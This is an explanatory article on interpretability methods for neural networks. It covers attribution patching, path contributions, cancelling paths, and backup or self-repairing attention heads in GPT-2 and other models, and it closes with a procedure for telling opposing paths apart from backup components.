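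y = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 1

When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the two ReLU units have values of 3 and 1, and y = 3. A small increase in x₂ raises both units equally. One adds to the output and the other subtracts from it, so the gradient for x₂ is exactly zero.

Patching x₂ from 4 to 2 lowers y to 2, because the subtracting unit switches off below x₂ = 3 and no longer offsets the other unit. The true effect is −1, but attribution patching estimates 0 × (−2) = 0. GradDrop would also return zero because both units are in the same layer, so dropping that layer removes both paths. GradDrop can separate paths that run through different layers, but not paths through different components of one layer.

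Lim and colleagues suggest explaining a prediction by a path that supports it. Here, that would mean crediting x₂ with a positive influence through the adding unit. They prefer this to summing paths that favour different classes, which they consider inconsistent. But raising x₂ from 4 to 5 would leave y at 3. A reader who saw only the supporting path would expect y to rise, and showing both paths would avoid this mistake.

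### Later corrections to attribution patching

Two papers from 2026 try to make the estimates more accurate in general. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the approximation. For an activation that is a single number, it is:

correction = ½ × curvature × (change in activation)²

Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes. In the invented example, let t run from 0 to 1 as the activation moves from its old value to its new one, and suppose the indirect effect is −0.99t + 0.09t². The gradient at t = 0 gives an estimate of −0.99 for the indirect effect. Correcting for curvature adds 0.09, which raises the estimated total effect from 0.01 to the true value of 0.10.

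Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. For the cancelling neuron, it is 0.09 / 0.01 = 9. If the direct effect were −1.00 instead, the paths would reinforce each other, the estimate would be −1.99, and the score would be only 0.05. A high score can warn of cancellation, because cancellation shrinks the estimate in the denominator. Strong curvature along a single path can also raise the score. In Pythia-410M, a smaller model from the same family, flagging every score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

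When the patch changes the activation a lot, one correction at the start can overshoot. A multi-step version divides the change into smaller steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model must identify which of two people in a sentence received something.

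| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on some tasks but barely works on others. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version doubled the error. These figures cover only components with large total effects, so they don't measure how well the correction recovers components whose effects nearly cancel.

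One attention head in GPT-2 had the 7th-largest true effect in the names task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4, so the head ranked only 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from curvature in the network after the patched component. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They say that the fixes of Kramár and colleagues account only for the component's own curvature. That is a fair description of the fix for attention weights, but GradDrop removes paths throughout the network. Zhang and Wang mention cancellation as a known problem but leave the earlier method out of their comparison, so their results don't show which approach handles cancellation better.

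The one-step correction would also fail in the small ReLU network. Its theory assumes a smooth response, but a ReLU unit has no curvature except where it switches on or off, so the correction is zero and the reliability score is 0/0. The five-step version gives −0.8, close to the true −1, because some of its steps fall where the subtracting unit is off.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, correct the estimates with measurements instead of calculus. They found that many components' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. In each layer they tested of Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 14,336 neurons per layer, they measured 256 neurons exactly. They chose 64 of these to represent the whole layer and the other 192 because their estimates were the largest. They then added the median error of the 64 to the estimates for all unmeasured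 neurons. This reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates.

This correction removes errors that many neurons share, which is a different problem from cancellation. A neuron with an estimate of 0.01 and a true effect of 0.10 would get the same shift as a typical neuron. Its estimate is too small for it to be selected for its own measurement, and it has less than a 0.5% chance of being one of the 64. A version that learns each component's usual error from earlier prompts could help if the cancellation recurred, but it also selects the components with the largest estimates for measurement.

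Zhang and colleagues also tested the ranking of Kramár and colleagues, which includes GradDrop. On the names task, using it to choose which neurons to measure gave a relative error of 1.286%, against 1.292% for the plain ranking, and took about a third longer. The gains on the other two tasks were similarly small. This is not a strong test of GradDrop, because an error summed over thousands of neurons would barely change if the method found two or three that the plain ranking missed. The plain ranking's own results are better evidence. With its top neurons measured, it found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest true effects in each layer, which suggests that cancellation seldom hid a neuron with a large total effect in these tasks.

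### Patching one path at a time

Better estimates of total effects don't reveal the separate effects of +1.00 and −0.90, because the two still sum to 0.10. Path patching, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, measures the effects of chosen paths separately. The analyst gives chosen paths the values they would have on the second input, keeps every other path on the first input, and records the change in the output. For the invented neuron, patching only the direct path would give +1.00, and patching only the paths through later layers would give −0.90 if the two do not interact.

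However, each path or group of paths needs its own run. The method is practical for testing a path that someone already suspects, but there are far too many paths to try them all. The result can also depend on what the other paths are doing. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a network that has two inputs, a and b. An intermediate unit computes c = a × b, and the output is d = a + b − c.

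If a = −1 and b = 2, then c = −2 and d = 3. In the baseline, both inputs are zero. An analyst can remove one path by giving it its baseline value while the rest stay on, or keep one path on and give the rest their baseline values. The last column gives Liu and colleagues' measure.

| Path | Removing only this path | Keeping only this path | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | −1 | −1 | −1 |
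| a → c → d | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| b → c → d | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| b → d | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Only the last column adds up to the output. Removing paths one at a time counts the product a × b twice, because c becomes zero when either input does, while keeping one path at a time never counts it. The path contribution is the average of the two results, which in this network is also the path's Shapley value.

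The contributions of a along its two paths are −1 and +1, so its overall contribution is zero. Liu and colleagues point out that a would seem unimportant if we analyzed only its own contribution. Activation patching would reveal its effect. Setting a to zero lowers the output from 3 to 2, so a has a total effect of +1 when b is present. When b is absent, its effect is −1. The zero is the average of these two effects, much as the symmetric Shapley value of age was an average over two orders. The paths do oppose each other, but a's contribution is zero because a interacts with b, whereas a feature whose paths cancel outright has a total effect of zero.

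### Signed edges and the ranking of nodes

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace computations in language models. The nodes in these graphs are internal features of the network, and each edge has a positive or negative weight that represents the effect of one node on another. Liu and colleagues class attribution graphs with the methods that find important units and combine them into a circuit without measuring individual paths.

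A full graph is too large to read, so an analyst has to rank the nodes and remove the weak ones. Suppose node A has an edge of +1.00 to the output and an edge of +1.00 to node B, which has an edge of −0.90 to the output. Adding the signed effects of A's two paths gives A an influence of 0.10, so the analyst may remove it. Adding their absolute values gives 1.90, so the analyst keeps it.

With absolute values, a node with many tiny paths of mixed signs can score as high as a node with one strong path. Readers need to know which rule selected the nodes and see the signs of the remaining edges. Merging several nodes into one can also hide cancellation, because opposing edges add up to a single weak edge.

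### Measuring every path at once

Complete Path Contribution, the method of Liu and colleagues, gives each path from input to output its own signed number. The input x moves in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value as α goes from 0 to 1. For a path through units A₁, A₂ and so on up to the output y, the contribution is:

C = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂Aₙ) × … × (∂A₂/∂A₁) × (∂A₁/∂x) × (dx/dα) dα

The product inside the integral is the effect that a tiny step in the input has through this one path. The integral adds up these effects over the whole change in input, as integrated gradients do for an input feature. In the small ReLU network, moving x₂ from 2 to 4 changes the output from 2 to 3. The path through the adding unit contributes +2, and the one through the subtracting unit contributes −1. The gradient at x₂ = 4 is zero, but the integral also includes the values of x₂ before the subtracting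 unit switches on.

The contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. Sums hold at every level: the paths through a neuron add up to that neuron's contribution, and the contributions of the neurons in a layer add up to the change in the output. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is equivalent to "influence paths", which other researchers introduced in 2020. Liu and colleagues add the sums at every level, which let them compare how much cancellation occurs at each one, and a way to find the strongest paths without listing them all.

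The search builds paths one unit at a time. For each unfinished path, it calculates an upper limit on the contribution of any completion, and it always extends the path with the highest limit. When a finished path's contribution exceeds every remaining limit, no undiscovered path can be stronger. The search ranks paths by absolute contribution, so a strong positive path and the strong negative path that cancels it both appear near the top.

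In a network with 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons each, the search found the strongest 100,000 of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. Following the most important neurons from layer to layer is much less efficient, because a strong path can run through a neuron whose overall contribution is small. In a smaller network with three hidden layers, this method had to list roughly 10,000 times as many paths as requested to find all the strongest ones.

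The method does not yet scale to individual neurons in large language models. The table of gradients between two layers would take 2.5 terabytes for GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and the search has no guaranteed limit on its running time.

### A silent neuron

Liu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached over 95% accuracy. They then looked for a "silent" neuron, one that is often active but whose activity is a poor indicator of its contribution to the correct answer. They chose a neuron in the first hidden layer that responds to images of the digit 3 but adds almost nothing to the network's score for "3". This neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths through the next two layers to that score.

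Across images of 3, the neuron's net effect was close to zero because its positive and negative paths almost exactly offset each other. The totals for these paths were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a strong net effect, such as its positive effect on the score for "9" and its negative effect on the score for "8". These totals changed little when the researchers replaced the black baseline image with a grey, white or average one.

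Liu and colleagues then grouped the 16,384 paths by the neuron they passed through in the second hidden layer. Many groups had a total close to zero, in some because strong positive and negative paths cancelled, and in others because every path was weak. A method that measures only the total can't distinguish these cases, so a small effect alone is not evidence of cancellation.

They picked this neuron because it appeared to have no effect, so it can't show how common cancellation is. They repeated the calculation for all 128 neurons in the first layer, with every combination of ten digits and ten output scores. The neuron made some contribution in 12,400 of these cases. For each one, they divided the sum of the contributions' absolute values by the absolute value of the contributions' sum. This ratio equals 1 when nothing cancels. It was about three times as high for the full paths as for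 each neuron's 128 connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three random starting points gave nearly the same distribution of ratios.

Splitting a sum into finer parts can reveal more cancellation but never less, so the measured amount could not have fallen. But it did not have to rise this much, and an analyst who stopped at the connections between neighbouring layers would have missed most of the opposing effects in this network. Cases with the same net contribution also varied widely in how much cancellation they involved, so weak paths and cancelling paths are both common.

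The researchers tested the calculated contributions by intervening on the network. For each of the 100 combinations of digit and score, they patched all of the silent neuron's positive paths together, then all of its negative paths, and then all 16,384 paths. The output changed by close to the amounts that the path contributions predicted. For this network, then, the large positive and negative totals describe the effects of changing the paths, not just a way of dividing up a small number.

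Paths may also describe the network more compactly, depending on how one counts. In the same kind of network, fewer than 0.1% of the paths from input to output were enough to account for half the output, compared with about 10% of the neurons in a layer. But the network has about 1.6 billion such paths, so 0.1% could be over a million paths, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons.

Liu and colleagues found similar opposition between attention heads in a larger image classifier, a transformer. They measured paths that pass through one head in an earlier layer and another in a later one. For images of four kinds of object, these paths had positive and negative totals of similar size, so their net contribution was small. The leading patterns among the paths sometimes changed sign between images of the same object, so averaging over images would hide part of what remained after this cancellation.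 Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what the patterns mean.

### Opposing paths in a model of the retina

A network's function can depend on cancellation. In the retina, light excites cells through some pathways and inhibits them through others. These effects cancel in a uniform area but not near an edge, which makes edges stand out. A researcher who measured only the net effect of light in a uniform area would find almost nothing, even though both kinds of pathway were active.

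Liu and colleagues analysed a network that predicts how 36 ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, respond in a mouse watching natural films. It has two hidden layers of 16 channels, each standing for a type of cell, so 16 × 16 = 256 paths lead to each ganglion cell. In the typical cell, the absolute contributions summed to 6.2 times the net output, ranging from 2.7 to 12.8 times across the 36 cells. Inhibition made up 45% of the absolute total.

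In the cell examined most closely, the strongest inhibitory paths ran through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones. The inhibitory paths became active just when the excitatory paths peaked, which suggests that they sharpen a burst of firing instead of holding the cell back all the time. This pattern could not be seen in the contributions of single channels, because each channel carried both kinds of path.

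These results are better supported for the network than for the mouse. Across the 36 cells, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.42, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings. A second network trained on the same data had almost the same amount of cancellation in the main cell, with a ratio of 3.1 compared with 3.0, so the pattern does not depend on a single training run. But two networks can match each other and still differ from the retina, and the researchers did not block any of these pathways in a real eye. Each of the 256 paths also sums over many positions in the image, so excitation at one position can still cancel inhibition at another within the same path.

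## How do opposing paths differ from backup components?

The silent neuron in the digit network had almost no net effect because its positive and negative paths offset each other. A patching score can also be near zero because another component takes over when an analyst removes the one under study, or because the component matters only when certain other components are active. Opposing paths both operate whenever the network runs normally, while a backup component contributes little until another component fails.

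### Three small models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses two tiny models to distinguish opposing paths from backups. In both models, a component x copies the input u, and the output is x + L, where L is a later component's contribution. In the opposing-paths model, L = −x, so the later component cancels whatever x contributes. In the backup model, L is zero while x equals u, but becomes u if an intervention changes x. Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both models.

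In a similar model of the remaining cause, the output is L = x × w, where w is a partner component that also equals u. Changing x has no effect unless w is active.

Suppose u is 1 on a "clean" prompt and 0 on a "corrupted" one. An analyst can patch x in two directions. To set x back, the analyst runs the clean prompt with x at its corrupted value and records how far the output falls. To restore x, the analyst runs the corrupted prompt with x at its clean value and records how far the output rises.

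| Model | Effect of restoring x | Effect of setting x back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing paths | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Needs a partner | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In these idealised cases, restoring x and setting it back are together enough to distinguish opposing paths from backups. Restoring x, which interpretability researchers call "denoising", measures its pure indirect effect. Setting it back, which they call "noising", measures its total indirect effect. The difference between the two effects is the interaction term. Most interpretability researchers report only the effect of noising, which is zero for both opposing paths and backups.

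### How GPT-2 names the right person

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it converts scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

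Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads together detect which name occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use that information to reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name. Three name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output, while two negative name-mover heads lower that name's score.

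The researchers discovered the seventh group unexpectedly, when they knocked out all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the researchers labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could favour spare capacity.

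### The Hydra effect combines two mechanisms

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters that had been trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only explanation. On each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

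When the researchers removed a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. Only some of this compensation came from backups. Late MLP layers, which process each text position separately, normally lower the score of the most likely next word. When the researchers removed an attention layer that promoted this word, the MLP layers lowered its score less. These MLP layers are active in the ordinary run, so this part of the compensation comes from opposing paths. It was largest in the later layers. For layer 23 of 32, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in the effect of removing the layer, and almost all of that compensation came from the MLP layers.

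Compensation also varies from one word to the next. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the part of a removed component's direct effect that changes later in the model make up for. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They measured individual heads in several models on ordinary text and found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount for the same head differed greatly between words. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. A single prompt is therefore poor evidence about whether a head has a backup.

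### Copy suppression is an opposing path

L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero) is one of GPT-2's negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that, on ordinary web text, if earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing that word makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything else the head does, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

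In the names task, the name movers predict "Mary", which appeared earlier in the sentence, so the negative heads suppress it. Each name mover therefore raises the score for "Mary" directly and lowers it through the negative heads. Both of these opposing paths are active in the ordinary run.

If an analyst removes the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress. This looks like the work of a backup if the analyst measures only the final score. McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The heads' attention separates the two mechanisms:

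| Type of head | While the name movers work | After their removal |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to the name and lowers its score | Attends less, so lowers the score less |
| Backup | Attends less to the name and adds less to its score | Attends more, so raises the score more |

McDougall and colleagues could better explain what activates the negative heads than what activates the backup heads. Removing only the part of the name movers' output that directly promotes the name did little to activate most backup heads, so those heads must respond to some other part of the output.

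Opposition may be common in ordinary runs of larger models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to a model's internal state. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the contribution of the layer before it. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and +1 the same direction. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared later, so the models learn it.

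Unlike a backup, this correction occurs without an ablation to trigger it. But a reversal inside the network does not show how much of any answer's score cancels. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the results on the names task.

### Restoring a head and setting it back

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both directions of patching for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts from the names task. Each corrupted prompt kept the clean prompt's wording but used three random names, so no name was repeated. The table shows the average effects on the logit difference for seven of the heads.

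| Head | Group | Restoring | Interaction term | Setting back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 |
| L10H2 | Backup | +0.126 | −0.074 | +0.052 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |

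L9H9 has the largest effect of any head when restored but only the 12th largest when set back. The usual patching score of +0.294 leaves out most of the effect the head can have. L9H6, a name mover, even looks harmful, because setting it back raises the logit difference by 0.473. It ranks 142nd out of 144 heads by that score.

The induction and duplicate-token heads show the reverse pattern. L5H5 has the second-largest effect when set back, but almost none when restored. It helps pass on which name occurred twice. The corrupted prompt has random names instead of Mary and John, so even with this information, the later heads have no "Mary" to copy. An analyst who used only restoring would miss most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

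L10H7 works against the correct answer, with a large negative effect in both directions. Its influence is not hidden, because either score would reveal it. The cancellation occurs in the name movers' effects, which pass partly through L10H7.

### Why −2.281 is not the effect of a path

The −2.281 for L9H9 is the difference between two experiments, so it does not belong to any one path. This makes L9H9 different from age in the insurance example, where a direct effect of +0.60 and an indirect effect of −0.56 left a total of 0.04, even though the numbers look similar. If L9H9 had one path worth +2.575 and another worth −2.281, and these effects simply added up, restoring the head would change both paths and give +0.294, the same as setting it back. Restoring it instead gives +2.575.

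L9H9 has a smaller effect when the rest of the network processes the clean prompt. After an analyst resets L9H9, the other name movers still copy "Mary", some backup heads contribute more, and the negative heads suppress less. The interaction term combines all these effects.

Part of a negative interaction term could still come from an opposing path. L10H7 suppresses a word only if the word appeared earlier. If an analyst restores L9H9 on the corrupted prompt, L10H7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to, so this negative path should be mostly inactive there, while it is active on the clean prompt. A negative interaction term therefore shows that a head's effect depends on its context, but not that a backup is responsible.

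Additive opposing paths and a component that does nothing both leave an interaction term of zero, so an analyst who finds near-zero scores in both directions still has to measure the paths separately to tell which is present.

### The choice of prompts changes the ranking

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared how the two directions rank all the heads in a model. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

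| Task | Model | Difference between clean and corrupted prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | The two names swap places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | One pronoun changes | 0.603 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.513 |
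| Names | GPT-2 small | Random names replace the originals | 0.509 |
| Names | GPT-2 medium | Random names replace the originals | 0.15 |
| Later year | GPT-2 XL | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | 0.10 |

In the later-year task, the model completes a sentence about an event that lasted from one year to another. The researchers attribute high agreement to similar prompts, since a small change in the input usually causes little interaction. That explains much of the pattern but not all of it, because the gender-bias prompts differ by only one pronoun, yet the correlation is 0.603.

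Choosing similar prompts to avoid interaction can hide important components. When the two names swap places, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so patching cannot show which heads detect the repetition. All four induction heads, including L5H5, then drop out of the top 26. The two rankings agree closely because both miss these heads, so high agreement does not guarantee that an analyst has found every important component.

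### Removing more heads can do less damage

Single-head scores also fail to predict the effect of removing several heads together. In the names task, setting back the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while setting back all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation lowered it less in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result is not due to a few unusual prompts.

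The heads outside the circuit normally help the model, but they push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone. Setting them back lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone. The 4.75 therefore includes damage from these heads and overstates how much the circuit alone contributes.

The later-year task provides a simpler case of overlap. In GPT-2 small, removing one early MLP layer lowered the score by 0.374, and removing another lowered it by 0.517. These effects sum to 0.891, but removing both layers lowered the score by 1.107. Each layer made up for part of the other's absence, although earlier work had described the early MLP layers mostly as a chain in which each depends on those before it.

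### Three supposed backups that do not respond

A backup should matter more after the component it replaces is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by setting each backup head back twice, once with the name movers intact and once with all three removed. With the name movers removed, L10H2's effect rose from +0.05 to +0.31, while the effects of L10H6 and L11H9 rose less, by 0.10 and 0.07. L11H2 changed from harmful (−0.36) to helpful (+0.24).

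By contrast, the effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 changed by no more than 0.02, although Wang and colleagues had described all three as similar to name movers. The way they selected heads could explain the mismatch. They chose heads that had strong direct effects after the name movers were removed, and a head that was contributing all along could meet this condition without changing. L10H10, for instance, already has an effect of +0.481 when restored on its own.

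The two studies also differ in that the earlier one measured direct effects, while the later one let all subsequent heads respond. A head's direct effect could increase while later heads offset the increase. The later result is therefore good evidence that the three heads provide little net protection, but weaker evidence that their own behaviour stays the same.

The interaction terms would not have identified the true backups. L10H10 has a term of −0.368 but does not respond when the name movers are removed, while L10H2 does respond and has a term of only −0.074. A single-head interaction term combines a head's relationships with the whole network, so finding a backup requires testing specific components together.

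Testing components together can also identify a head that depends on others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each S-inhibition head with each head that helps detect the repeated name. In all 36 pairs, removing one head made the other less effective, whereas removing a component makes its backup more effective.

### Holding later components fixed

In the three small models, an analyst can set x back while holding L at its value from the clean run, which stops the later component from responding. The table gives the fall in the output, so a negative number means the output rose. Removing L means setting it to zero, its value on the corrupted prompt.

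| Model | L in the clean run | Setting x back, L held | Removing L alone | Removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing paths | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs a partner | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Holding L fixed reveals the direct effect of x in both the opposing-paths model and the backup model, because it blocks the negative path in the first and the replacement in the second. It therefore doesn't distinguish them. The models differ in the clean run, where the opposing component is already lowering the output, so removing it alone raises the output, whereas the backup is idle, so removing it alone changes nothing. In the partner model, x works only through L, so holding L fixed removes the effect of x.

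Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Slaying the Hydra*. They call the components held fixed "witnesses", a term from the theory of actual causality, which asks what brought about a particular outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw.

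Input features can act as backups too. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. It rejects a woman who also has a poor score. Changing her gender alone would not get her the loan, because the bank would then check her score and reject her for that. If we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, changing her gender would change the decision. Her score was a backup reason for rejection, and no effects cancelled in the original decision.

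An analyst rarely knows in advance which variables to hold fixed, so Urbaniak and colleagues average the effect over many randomly chosen sets of witnesses. This avoids an exhaustive search, but if only a few sets reveal the dependence, the sample may miss them, or the many uninformative sets may outweigh them in the average.

In the names task, averaging over witnesses reversed the order of the two groups of heads:

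| Group | Usual score, later heads free to respond | Average score with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The usual score ranks the backups above the name movers, the heads they back up. With witnesses, the name movers score almost twice as high as the backups. Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit implies this order, so the method corrects a known error. But the comparison does not show how much of the increase in the name movers' score comes from blocking backups. Holding all the later heads fixed would also keep the negative heads suppressing "Mary" at full strength, which would raise the name movers' score even if no backups existed.

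### What JuntaLearner adds, and where it falls short

Averaging over sets takes too long in a large model, so Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues developed a faster method called JuntaLearner:

1. Give every attention head an adjustable score that controls how likely the method is to select it.
2. Draw several sets of heads, and optionally choose some later heads as witnesses.
3. Set back each set of heads, hold any witnesses fixed, and measure how much task performance falls.
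4. Raise the scores of heads whose inclusion makes the fall larger.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets, then rank the heads by the adjustments recorded along the way.

Drawing sets of heads helps even without witnesses. If a set contains both a name mover and its backup, the method removes them together and reveals their joint effect. Starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better predicted results on all three models tested than using single heads throughout.

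JuntaLearner, using one configuration per model, did slightly better than a careful simple method that sets back one head at a time and ranks the heads by signed effect. The scores are averages over 15 model-task combinations, and higher is better.

| Measure | JuntaLearner | One head at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of performance when the top heads are removed | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Performance kept by the top heads alone | 0.59 | 0.59 |
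| Loss on the target task minus damage to other tasks | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Choosing the best configuration for each task raised the last score to 0.54, but picking the best of many runs by the same measure used to judge them makes a method look better than it is. JuntaLearner's clearest practical advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was slower than exact patching.

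These results provide little support for witnesses in particular, because none of the three standard configurations used any. Holding all eligible witnesses fixed lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3-1.7B, it reduced damage to other tasks relative to the loss on the target task, but worsened the other two measures. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 may have more backups that serve several functions, but did not test this. For now, the evidence better supports using witnesses to diagnose particular heads than using them routinely in circuit discovery.

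The main experiments also held only attention heads fixed. MLP layers could still respond, and they produced much of the compensation that McGrath and colleagues found. The final normalisation step also compensates, because it divides the network's internal state by its overall size. Removing a head often makes that state smaller, so the division amplifies everything else.

The amplification can hide much of a head's direct contribution. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which a head directly contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes the normalisation amplify the rest by 2%, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The score falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Isolating the direct effect therefore requires holding the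 normalisation factor fixed too.

### A procedure for telling the causes apart

1. Choose prompt pairs that change the information the component might use, and patch in both directions. Look at individual prompts as well as averages, because opposite effects on different prompts can also average to zero.
2. If setting the component back has a large effect but restoring it has little, the component probably needs partners. Remove the suspected partners and check that its effect shrinks.
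3. If setting it back has little effect, repeat the measurement with later components and the normalisation factor held at their clean values. If a large effect appears, find out which later components had been offsetting it.
4. Remove each of those components on its own from the clean run. If the output improves, the component was part of an opposing path. If little changes, it may be a backup, so remove it together with the original component and check for a much larger loss.
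5. If the score stays near zero even with later components held fixed, patch the indirect paths separately. Strong effects of opposite sign indicate cancellation between those paths. If every path is weak on varied prompts, the component probably has little influence on the task.
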